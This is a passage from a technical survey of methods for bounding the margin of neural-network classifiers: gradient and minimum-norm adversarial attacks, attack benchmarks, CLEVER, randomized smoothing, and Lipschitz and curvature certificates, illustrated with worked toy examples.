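| One-gradient estimate | 1.5 | 0.316 |
| DeepFool, before the extra 2% | 1.5 | 0.466 |
| First crossing along the gradient | 1.0 | 0.489 |
| Margin | 0.816 | 0.445 |

Neither search is always better. On the ellipse, the line search stops exactly at the boundary point (2,0), whereas DeepFool overshoots it. Both miss the margin of 0.816 because they move along the x-axis, and the two nearest boundary points are above and below it. On the cubic, DeepFool ends closer to the input because its later steps turn towards the nearest boundary point. All four results are upper bounds on the margin, since each search ends at a point that has a different label or lies on the boundary (to within rounding).

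With several classes, Brau and colleagues either search along a separate gradient for each rival class and keep the shortest distance, or run one search using the gap to the highest-scoring rival. The single search takes less computation, but in their tests it usually gave larger distances.

### A bound on the error near a smooth boundary

The advantage of the line search is that one can analyse its error. Brau and colleagues prove that, for inputs close enough to a smooth boundary,

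t/ρ ≤ margin ≤ t.

One can choose any ρ above √2 and up to 2, and the choice affects how close the input must be to the boundary. The right-hand inequality holds for every input, because t is the distance to a boundary point. The left-hand inequality would make t/ρ a certificate.

The theorem assumes that the score has derivatives of every order, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary stays within a bounded region. The last assumption matters because a curve such as y = sin(x²) has waves that become narrower without limit as x grows, so no single distance counts as "close enough" along the whole curve. Brau and colleagues meet this condition for a network by altering the score far from the data.

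The proof compares the gradient line with the shortest path. Let p be the boundary point nearest to the input and r the distance to it, which is the margin. Close to a smooth boundary, two things are true:

- The gradient at the input differs in direction from the gradient at p by at most some angle α. The gradient at p lies along the shortest path.
- The part of the boundary within distance r of p lies between two parallel planes, each at a distance βr from p, where β is a number between 0 and 1.

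A line that leaves the input at an angle of at most α to the shortest path reaches the farther plane within a distance of (1 + β)r/cos α. The label there differs from the input's, so the line must already have crossed the boundary. This argument works only if the line meets the plane within distance r of p, which is certain when β is at most cos 2α. Setting β = cos 2α makes this distance 2r cos α, so ρ = 2 cos α.

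The boundary must be nearly flat when ρ is near √2, but the gradient may be off by almost 45 degrees. As ρ increases toward 2, the boundary may bend much more, while the allowed error in the gradient's direction shrinks to almost zero.

The distance from the boundary over which the conditions hold depends on the length of the score's gradient and how fast the gradient changes. Let m be the smallest gradient length near the boundary, and let H be the largest norm there of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. The angle condition holds at least up to a distance of ½(1 − cos α)·m/H, and the flatness condition at least up to 2 cos(2α)·m/H. Both hold at least up to the smaller of these distances, which is greatest when the two are equal, at α ≈ 43°. This gives ρ ≈ 1.461 and a valid zone that extends at least 0.135·m/H from the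 boundary. For a linear score, H is zero, so the zone has no limit.

On the ellipse, H is 2 and m is about 0.97, so the guarantee covers inputs within about 0.065 of the boundary. The input (1, 0) is much farther away, but the inequality happens to hold there, because 1/1.461 is 0.684 and the margin is 0.816. It fails at (0.5, 0). The gradient line again reaches the boundary at (2, 0), so t is 1.5 and t/ρ is 1.027, but the margin is only 0.957. Using the formula to certify this input would therefore give a radius within which the label changes.

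### The bound on trained networks

Using the theorem requires knowing the width of the valid zone, but not the margin. The margin is no larger than t, so if t is smaller than the width, the input must be in the zone. The width depends on the smallest gradient and the largest Hessian over a whole neighbourhood of the boundary, which Brau and colleagues acknowledge are not easy to find for deep networks in general.

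ReLU networks do not satisfy the assumptions, because their gradients jump from one linear region to the next. Brau and colleagues reply that one can regard such a network as an approximation of a smooth function. But the gradient of a smooth function that closely follows a ReLU network has to change quickly wherever two linear regions meet, so H is large and the guaranteed zone is narrow.

They therefore estimated the width from data for four image classifiers. They computed a reference distance for each image with a long optimization, using up to 10,000 steps for each of 12 settings. The estimated width was the smallest reference distance, among a random 60% of the test images, at which t exceeded 1.461 times that distance. The table gives averages in the 2-norm, with a separate line search for each rival class.

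| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient line | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 3.67 |
| DeepFool | 1.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| Long optimization | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 2.62 |
| Estimated width of the valid zone | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary along the gradient line was on average more than twice the distance found by the long optimization, and DeepFool's distance was almost one and a half times as long. The estimated zones are also narrow. On all four data sets, the average image is well outside the zone, so most images would have no certificate even if the estimated width were correct.

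Brau and colleagues tested the estimated widths by running DeepFool and three other attacks on each image, limited to changes smaller than t/1.461. No attack can succeed inside a valid zone, so a single success shows that an estimated width is too large. None succeeded on MNIST or the traffic signs, but an attack succeeded on one image in Fashion-MNIST and one in CIFAR-10. (A figure caption in the paper counts one image in total.)

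The widths for the other two data sets are not proven either. An image outside the sample might violate the inequality closer to the boundary. The reference distances, which the paper calls the ground truth, also come from a search. If that search missed a closer point, the true ratio of t to the margin is larger than the calculated one, and a violation may have gone unnoticed. Brau and colleagues describe the estimated width as only an upper bound on the theoretical one, but a certificate requires a lower bound.

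### Searches that continue after the label changes

DeepFool stops at the first point with a different label, and the line search follows a single direction. Minimum-norm attacks use more computing time to keep searching after they cross the boundary, looking for a differently labelled point closer to the input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that the problem they address has no closed-form solution and that every distance they report is an upper bound on the margin.

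Penalty methods combine the two aims in one quantity and minimize it by gradient descent:

‖z‖ + c · max(0, lead of the predicted class at x + z).

The lead is the predicted class's logit minus the highest rival logit, and c is its weight in the objective. If c is too small, the minimum is at z = 0, and the label stays the same. On the ellipse, the objective is 0.75c at z = 0 and 0.816 at the nearest boundary point, so c must exceed about 1.09. Nobody knows the right value for a deep network in advance, so the search repeats the whole descent for many values of c. The best-known method of this kind is Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack. The long optimization of Brau and colleagues is a variant. Both are accurate but slow.

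Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), by Jérôme Rony and colleagues, does not need c. It keeps a current radius around the input, takes a step along the gradient of the loss, and moves the result onto the sphere with that radius. If the label there differs from the input's, it reduces the radius, and otherwise it enlarges it. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to other norms. Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD, an attack designed for a fixed radius, to adjust its radius in the same way. They set the starting radius with the one-gradient estimate, so an error in the estimate affects only where the search begins.

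The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) is closer to DeepFool. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, observe that DeepFool tends to go farther than necessary because its steps don't take the original input into account. FAB also linearizes the score at the current point, but it finds two points on the resulting flat boundary, one nearest the current point and one nearest the original input. The next point is a weighted average of the two, moved slightly farther to help it cross the real boundary. Whenever the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues. At the end, it uses a few more evaluations to locate the crossing between the best point and the original input more precisely.

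A simplified version of FAB, which always uses the point nearest to the original input, shows the effect on the ellipse. Suppose the search starts slightly off the axis, at (1, 0.1), while still measuring distance from (1,0):

| Steps taken | Point | Distance from (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.310, 0.524) | 1.411 |
| 2 | (1.690, 0.626) | 0.932 |
| 3 | (1.467, 0.692) | 0.835 |
| 4 | (1.384, 0.724) | 0.819 |

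All four points have a different label from the input, so each one's distance from the input is an upper bound on the margin. These distances approach the margin of 0.816. From the same starting point, DeepFool crosses the boundary in one step and stops at a distance of 1.414.

A search that begins exactly at (1,0) never leaves the x-axis, because the gradient at every point on the axis lies along it. DDN, FAB and a penalty method would all end near (2,0), however many steps they took. A small random displacement is enough to break the symmetry, so most attacks allow random restarts, in which they repeat the search from a random point near the input and keep the best result. FAB picks these points at half the smallest distance found so far.

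### Comparisons at equal budgets

A search can usually improve its bound by running longer, so a fair comparison has to limit the computation. Some uses allow little computation. Burfitt and colleagues, for example, need upper bounds on the distance to the boundary for their geometric measurements, and chose the one-step FGSM because it is fast.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and some of those implementations on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The benchmark recorded the closest differently labelled point that the attack visited, because some programs return their last point even when an earlier one was better.

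The score for each attack compares it with the best result of all attacks on each image. To calculate it, Cinà and colleagues plot the share of images that an attack has not fooled against the permitted size of the change. The more effective the attack, the faster this curve falls and the smaller the area under it. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known distance on every image. In the 2-norm on CIFAR-10, the results included:

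| Attack | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 998 | 998 |
| APGD, run at several radii | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
| FMN | 90.8% | 998 | 998 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 40.6% | 256 | 255 |
| DeepFool, ART version | 32.3% | 269 | 1,341 |

DeepFool scores low partly because it stops once the label changes and does not use the rest of its budget to look for closer points. But the low scores also show that its distances are often far from the smallest known ones, which matters for research that treats DeepFool distances as margins.

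The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. In the 1-norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the ART library, which by default restarts the attack five times and so uses up the budget too early. On ImageNet in the 2-norm, the original version scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which used a different loss function, scored 95.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so for each attack there were some images where another attack found a closer point.

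Scionis and colleagues therefore combined attacks. They started with seven methods, random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. From these they built combinations that used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, adding at each stage whatever improved the result most per pass. They chose the combinations on 17 networks trained to be robust and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

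On the 13 test networks in the 2-norm, the average score rose from 98.8% with 4,000 passes to 99.6% with 12,000. AutoAttack, the usual standard for such tests, works at a fixed radius, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii and interpolated. By this measure, the largest combination equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in the 1-norm, 12 in the 2-norm and 10 in the max-norm. But at the single radius researchers normally use in the max-norm, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and did better on 8 of the 13.

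The difference can be large for individual networks. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of 1,000 images correctly classified with changes of up to 3 in the 2-norm. The combined attacks reduced this to 16.8% with 4,000 passes and 15.5% with 12,000. About 48 of the images therefore had margins below 3 that AutoAttack had not detected.

Additional passes can lower an upper bound on the margin but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to save time. If a new network already looks less robust after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, further passes on the new network cannot reverse the ranking. Further passes on the established network still could, because its measured distances are also upper bounds. Proving that one network has larger margins than another requires lower bounds for the first and upper bounds for the second.

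A search that fails to find a closer point does not prove that none exists. Using many attacks makes it less likely that a closer point is missed, but they can all miss it, especially if they share a weakness. Scionis and colleagues combined only attacks that use gradients, and they warn that their results are not reliable for networks that mask their gradients. The scores in both benchmarks have the same limitation. A score of 99.6% means that an attack came close to the shortest distances that any of the tested attacks found, and those distances may be well above the margins.

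### Training through the search

Each step of DeepFool is an explicit formula, so one can calculate how the distance it finds changes with the network's weights. Yan and colleagues use this to train networks with larger margins. They run up to six DeepFool steps on each training image and add a penalty to the usual loss. For correctly classified images, the penalty shrinks exponentially as the distance grows, so images close to the boundary count most. It applies only to the image with the smallest distance in each class of a training batch, and only if that distance is among the smallest fifth in the batch. For misclassified images, the penalty grows with the distance to the correct class.

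The weights affect each step through both the score and its gradient. Elsayed and colleagues treated the gradient as a constant, but Yan and colleagues also differentiated through it, which requires second derivatives. On MNIST, a small network trained in the usual way had a test error of 1.79%. Their penalty reduced it to 1.46% with the gradient held constant and to 0.90% with full differentiation. Training took 6 to 14 times as long per pass through the data and used 2 to 4 times as much memory.

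The improvements in accuracy were smaller on harder data. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network's error fell from 23.85% to 23.54%, while its average DeepFool distance more than doubled, from 0.82 to 1.74. The increase in distance is weaker evidence of a larger margin than it appears, because DeepFool was used for both training and measurement. Training can lengthen DeepFool's path without moving the nearest part of the boundary equally far. Yan and colleagues mention that in their earlier work, training against DeepFool also helped against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, but the distances they report for these networks come from DeepFool alone.

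## Estimates from random sampling

Random sampling examines points scattered all around the input, whereas a gradient search examines only the points on its own path. Sampling methods then use statistics to draw conclusions about the points they did not examine. Some of these conclusions are about a different classifier, or about something other than the margin.

### CLEVER: estimating the steepest gradient nearby

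The one-gradient estimate fails when the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. Dividing by the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood, instead of the norm at the input, gives a lower bound. Suppose the dual norm of the gradient of the logit gap g is at most L everywhere in a ball of radius R around the input x. Then, for every y in the ball,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖.

The smallest such L is the local Lipschitz constant. The gap must fall from g(x) to zero before the label can change, so the margin is at least g(x)/L, or at least R if R is smaller. On the ellipse example, where the gap at (1,0) is 0.75, the bound depends on the ball:

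| Radius R | Largest gradient norm L | 0.75/L | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.666 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.306 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 1 | 2.066 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| 5 | 10.01 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The bound cannot exceed the radius of the ball, but a larger ball contains steeper gradients, which lower the bound. The best radius here gives a bound of 0.586, while the margin is 0.816.

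For a deep network, finding L is itself a hard problem. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate it by sampling. Their score, CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), takes these steps for each rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball and compute the dual norm of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep only the largest of these norms.
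3. Repeat for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit an extreme value distribution to the maxima and take its upper end, a, as the estimate of L.
5. Report g(x)/a, or R if that is smaller.

The score is the smallest result over the rival classes. The fourth step is included because the largest sampled norm is probably below the true maximum. By a theorem of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, if the rescaled maximum of a batch approaches a distribution as the batch grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit. In this family, the probability that a batch maximum is below y is exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, where a is the upper limit. The fit chooses a, b and c.

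The theorem does not strictly apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues show for one hidden layer, so the maximum of a large enough batch is the highest of those values. In the two-unit ReLU example the norm can only be 0, 1 or √2, so there is no curve to fit. Large networks have so many values that the distribution looks smooth, and a statistical test did not reject the reverse Weibull family for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network. But the score depends on extrapolating beyond the observed maxima, and the test only checks the fit to those maxima.

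If a is smaller than L, the inequality no longer guarantees anything. For the ellipse with R = 1, any estimate below 0.919 would give a score above the margin. Such a low estimate is very unlikely with two inputs and thousands of samples, but images have far more dimensions. With 150,528 input numbers, a random point in a ball of radius 5 around the image is nearly always at a distance of almost 5 from it, but its displacement towards any particular boundary point is typically only about 0.013. The samples therefore give little information about the gradient along the short path that an attack would follow.

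### Comparison with attack distances

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on 11 networks. They used R = 5 and aimed the attack at a chosen class. The table gives some of the 2-norm averages when that class was the one ranked second.

| Network | Attack distance | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
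| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 |

The attack distance is an upper bound, so a valid lower bound cannot exceed it. The average score exceeds the average attack distance in 5 of the 33 comparisons in the 2-norm, including the first two rows, so the score must have been too high for at least some of those images. On Inception-v3, it exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On the other two ImageNet networks, it did so for at most 4% of images, and for none in the max-norm.

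Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small, and they infer that the attack is nearly optimal because the score and the attack distance are close. The two would also be close if both were somewhat above the margin. A score below the attack distance is consistent with a valid bound but does not prove that the score is one.

CLEVER is also slow for an estimate. One batch took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet and 8.9 on Inception-v3, so 500 batches take about 24 to 74 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores.

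### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and used the rounding network described earlier to show how wrong the estimate can be. Every gradient CLEVER samples on that network is zero, so it returns R, its highest possible value.

CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. This excludes the jumps but not Goodfellow's version with steep ramps, for which the inequality holds but L is so large that the true bound is close to zero. CLEVER's 512,000 samples around an ImageNet image would all miss the ramps only if the ramps covered about a trillionth of each step, which is much finer than 32-bit arithmetic can represent at ordinary pixel values. The ramp version is therefore mainly a theoretical counterexample, though the rounding version is easy to build. Goodfellow's more practical concern was that saturated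 units can also produce zero gradients, and a user who gets a high score has no warning that this has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. It uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and its random sample points are likely to fall outside small regions where gradients are masked. For rounding and similar steps, they ran the step as usual but treated its derivative as 1 when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images and a random target class. The average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 after reducing the colours from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 after JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

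This resolves the rounding example for users who know about the rounding, and Goodfellow had already accepted that they might get reasonable estimates this way. It does not address the more basic objection that the fitted maximum can be too small even when the gradients are useful.

The same reply proposes a second-order score for smooth networks. It uses the gradient at the input and samples the Hessian instead. If b is the gradient's length at the input and H the largest Hessian norm in the ball, the margin in the 2-norm is at least

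(−b + √(b² + 2H·g(x))) / H,

or R if that is smaller. For the ellipse, b is 0.5 and H is 2 everywhere, so no sampling is necessary and the formula certifies 0.651, more than any first-order bound above. For a deep network H is again an estimate. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, neither version was consistently higher.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, still presents CLEVER as the extreme-value method for estimating local Lipschitz constants.

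### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that sampling can give a lower bound on the margin. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any network and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate. The smoothed classifier gives x the label that the network most often gives to noisy copies of x.

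Let pA be a lower bound on the top class's share of these votes, and pB an upper bound on the share of every other class. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within the 2-norm radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

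The proof is based on the worst case, the network that loses its majority after the smallest movement of x. Moving x also moves the cloud of noisy copies. Among all two-class networks with vote share pA at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. This boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x for the vote share there to equal pA. The vote is tied when x reaches the boundary, and any other network keeps its majority at least until x has moved that far. The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because they are always compatible with this worst case.

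For a linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels, and the formula gives the exact margin. The linear example 3x + 4y − 5 has a Euclidean margin of 4 at (3, 4). With σ = 2, the share of votes is Φ(2), about 97.7%, so R is 2 × 2 = 4.

For other networks, the radius does not bound the original margin. Smoothing the ellipse classifier with σ = 0.5 gives a share of about 86% at (1,0) and a radius of 0.55. Suppose the original classifier also gave the other label on a tiny disc of radius 0.01, centred 0.1 from the input. Its margin would drop from 0.816 to 0.09. Only about 0.02% of the noisy copies would land in the disc, so the smoothed classifier's certified radius would still be 0.55. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for each prediction.

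### Confidence and cost

The exact vote shares also can't be computed for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence bound on its share. They use this bound as pA, set pB to 1 − pA, and abstain if pA is not above one half. With their settings, the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% for each input. If 90% of the votes go to one class and σ is 0.5, the radius is about 0.63 with 100,000 votes and 0.56 with 1,000.

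Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because more votes might have included some disagreement. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 2.5σ for 1,000 votes and 3.8σ for 100,000. Raising σ raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The best noise level for a radius of 3 was σ = 1, at which the network classified 44% of images correctly, and 12% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

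Two methods from 2026 reduce this computation by weakening the guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input. It then uses separate calibration data to measure how far the predictions exceed lower confidence bounds on the true shares, and chooses an allowance δ that covers most of these errors. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the predicted top share. If σ is 0.5, q is 0.93 and δ is 0.03, the radius is again 0.64, from a single run.

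The stated probability, such as 95%, now covers the choice of input as well as the sampling. Up to 5% of inputs could receive a radius that is too large, and these could all be of one difficult kind. The guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, which may not be true of inputs that an attacker has altered. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the method saved computation overall after about 100,000 predictions.

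*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does cover altered inputs. It replaces the certificate with a test that takes little compute and approves or rejects a prediction at a fixed radius. The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of inputs are both approved and mislabelled because of a change within that radius. One version applies the smoothing formula to this error rate. For α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, it calibrates the test to an error rate of 2.7% on noisy copies of clean inputs, because a change of that size can raise 2.7% to at most 5%.

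| Method on ImageNet, radius 0.14 | Guarantee | Images approved | Runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | for each input | 70.06% | 1,950 |
| Cheap test alone | average over inputs | 56.11% | 1 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | average over inputs | 72.35% | 779 |

Choosing the label takes 50 more runs in every row. The 5% is measured against all inputs rather than approved ones, so if the test approves 56% of inputs, as many as 9% of the approved predictions could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

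### The probability of failure under random noise

Other methods add random noise to the original network's input and measure how often the label changes. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the label stays the same under noise from a specified distribution within a given radius. Zhao excludes randomized smoothing from this category because it uses random votes to certify a radius within which no perturbation can change the label.

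The margin can be small even when random noise rarely changes the label, especially in many dimensions. For example, if Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 is added to every input of a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and a margin of 1, the noise vector is about 78 units long, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The label therefore changes with probability Φ(−5), or about 3 times in 10 million. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary needs a change of length just over 1.

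Sampling also cannot show that the probability of failure is zero. After 10,000 trials without a failure, one can be 99.9% confident only that the probability is below 0.07%. A failure does give an upper bound on the margin, though usually a very loose one.

Simple sampling is inefficient for very rare failures. Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to networks in 2019, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It keeps the samples closest to failure, generates new samples around them, and multiplies the proportions that reach each stage. Six stages that each keep a tenth of the samples give an estimated probability of one in a million. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use the technique for smoothing because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

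Recent work tries to make such estimates more accurate or more rigorous. *SCARCE* (2026) learns from data which regions lead to rare failures. On MNIST, its average error, measured against a much denser simulation, was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a traditional splitting method. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, warn that approximate methods can understate the proportion of adversarial examples, and use exact hypothesis tests to attach a confidence level to the estimate. Both methods estimate a probability of failure but don't give a distance within which failure is impossible.

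The difference between resisting random noise and resisting attacks also appears in training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. Training on adversarial examples generally improved resistance to both but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean data. Methods aimed at random noise kept clean accuracy higher but gave less protection against attacks. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that, for some classes of problems, robustness that allows even a tiny proportion of failures needs no more training data than ordinary learning, whereas worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily more.

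## Proven lower bounds on the margin

The score and gradient at an input describe a network only at that point, so they are compatible with almost any margin. A certificate also requires a proven limit on how much the network changes within a ball around the input. This limit can be a bound on the slope or curvature of the score, or a simpler function that provably stays below the network's lead throughout the ball. The lead is the predicted class's score minus a rival's, which for a two-class network is |f| at the input.

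### A limit on the slope

CLEVER estimates a bound from Hein and Andriushchenko, the smaller of |f|/L and R. This is a proven lower bound on the margin if L is a proven upper limit on the gradient's dual norm in the ball, rather than an estimate from samples.

The proof follows the straight path from the input to the nearest boundary point. Along this path, the lead never falls faster than the dual norm of the gradient, so the margin is at least |f| divided by the average dual norm along the path. The path isn't known in advance, so the bound uses L instead of this average, which makes it less accurate. For a linear classifier, L equals the average and the bound is exact.

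In the ellipse example at (1,0), the bound is at best 0.586, while the margin is 0.816. Most of the gap arises because the bound uses the gradient's maximum length in the ball instead of its average length on the shortest path to the boundary. The average is 0.98, but the length reaches 1.28 elsewhere in the ball.

For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko bound L from above using the slopes of the units. They use softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU whose slope increases with its input. The input to a unit with weights w changes by at most R‖w‖ within the ball, so the unit's slope stays between two known values. Choosing the slopes that make each term of the squared gradient length as large as possible gives an upper limit on L. The squaring units of the ellipse network also have increasing slopes, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.554 on the margin.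 This is less than 0.586 because the calculation allows both units to have their steepest slope at once, which doesn't happen at any point of the ball.

The technique works for deeper networks in principle, but the computation grows rapidly because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment. A single global constant, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, takes less computation and is valid when no activation has a slope above 1. In tests on networks with 1,024 hidden units and no special penalty, the certificates from the global constant averaged 69% of the local ones on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout, which randomly disables units during training, the figure was 13%. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that a good classifier is nearly flat over large areas and changes sharply between them, so one steep transition anywhere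 raises the constant used for every input.

The inequality holds even when the score is not smooth, and Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks in the paper that introduced CLEVER. However, the limit on the slope must hold throughout the ball. Many training methods penalize the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the scores' gradients, at the training inputs. This norm limits the slope only at the input itself, so a small value does not prove any positive lower bound on the margin, although Guo and Zhang describe the norm as a local Lipschitz constant.

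Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, tighten the Lipschitz constant by anchoring it at the input, so that it covers only pairs of points that include the input instead of every pair. For tanh, the ordinary constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is below 0.582. On the ellipse, the constant anchored at (1,0) for a ball of radius 0.816 is 0.919, and 0.75/0.919 = 0.816 is the margin itself. For a deep network, the exact anchored constant is also infeasible to compute, so Entesari and colleagues compute upper bounds on it layer by layer.

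### A limit on the curvature

For a smooth network, a proven upper limit M on the Hessian's norm can take the place of L. If g is the dual norm of the gradient at the input, Taylor's theorem gives

lead at x + z ≥ |f| − g‖z‖ − ½M‖z‖².

The margin is at least the distance at which the right side reaches zero. This is the second-order bound from the reply to Goodfellow by Weng and colleagues. As with the slope bound, the certificate cannot exceed the radius within which the limit is valid. (The statement of their theorem has the p-norm of the gradient, but the proof uses the dual norm, which is the correct one.)

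One can also write the bound as

margin ≥ 2|f| / (g + √(g² + 2M|f|)).

When M is zero, the bound equals the one-gradient estimate |f|/g. It has the same form as Yueksel's curvature correction, but Yueksel uses the curvature measured at the input in one direction, whereas M must bound the curvature in every direction at every point in the ball. On the ellipse, the measured curvature gives a distance of 1, which is too large, while the proven limit, M = 2, gives 0.651. At the centre of the ellipse, where the one-gradient estimate is infinite, the bound is √(2/2) = 1, which is the exact margin.

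The inequality needs a limit, M, only on how fast the lead curves downwards. In the cubic example, the second derivative is 6x. Setting M to its largest absolute value on the best ball gives a certificate of 0.245, slightly better than the 0.219 from the slope. But the lead is convex in the ball, so M can be zero, which makes the one-gradient estimate of 0.316 a certificate.

Entesari and colleagues work out when the curvature bound is at least as large as a slope bound r. Substituting r for ‖z‖ in the inequality gives the condition M ≤ 2(|f| − gr)/r². For the ellipse with r = 0.586, the right-hand side is 2.66, so M = 2 satisfies the condition.

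To find M for a deep network, they use a rule for two functions applied in succession. In the 2-norm, the curvature of the combination is at most

(slope of the later function) × (curvature of the earlier one) + (curvature of the later one) × (slope of the earlier one)²,

where each slope and curvature stands for an upper limit. Applying the rule layer by layer gives a limit for the whole network. The slopes multiply, so the limit can grow very quickly with depth. If every layer has a slope of at most 1, the limit is just the sum of the layers' own curvature limits. ReLU networks have no finite M.

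The same information can give an upper bound on the margin. After moving a distance t along the gradient in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead is at most |f| − gt + ½Mt². If g² is at least 2M|f|, this bound reaches zero, and the margin is at most (g − √(g² − 2M|f|))/M. At the input (1.9, 0) in the ellipse, the lower and upper bounds are 0.093 and 0.117, and the true margin is 0.1. Computing these bounds doesn't require evaluating the network at any other input. At (1, 0), the gradient is too small for the upper bound to apply.

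Entesari and colleagues tested lower and upper bounds on the margin of a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 56.19%. The lower bounds certified 47.16% of the test images as robust at a 2-norm radius of 36/255, or about 0.14 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The upper bounds showed that at most 49.74% could be robust at that radius, and an ordinary attack lowered that limit to 48.46%.

Low curvature gives a certified lower bound on the margin only if the curvature has a proven upper limit. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that training on adversarial examples greatly reduces the curvature of the loss, and that penalizing this curvature makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does. They approximate the loss as quadratic near the input, but do not prove how far from the input the approximation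 holds.

### When the curvature method gives the exact margin

The formula above uses only the size of the gradient and one limit on the curvature. A method that evaluates the network at other points can do better. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, consider the lowest value, over all points x, of

½‖x − u‖² + η f(x),

where u is the input and η is any fixed number. At the nearest boundary point f is zero, so the expression equals half the squared margin. Its lowest value over all points cannot be higher than that. Each η therefore gives a lower bound on the margin, provided one can find the lowest value.

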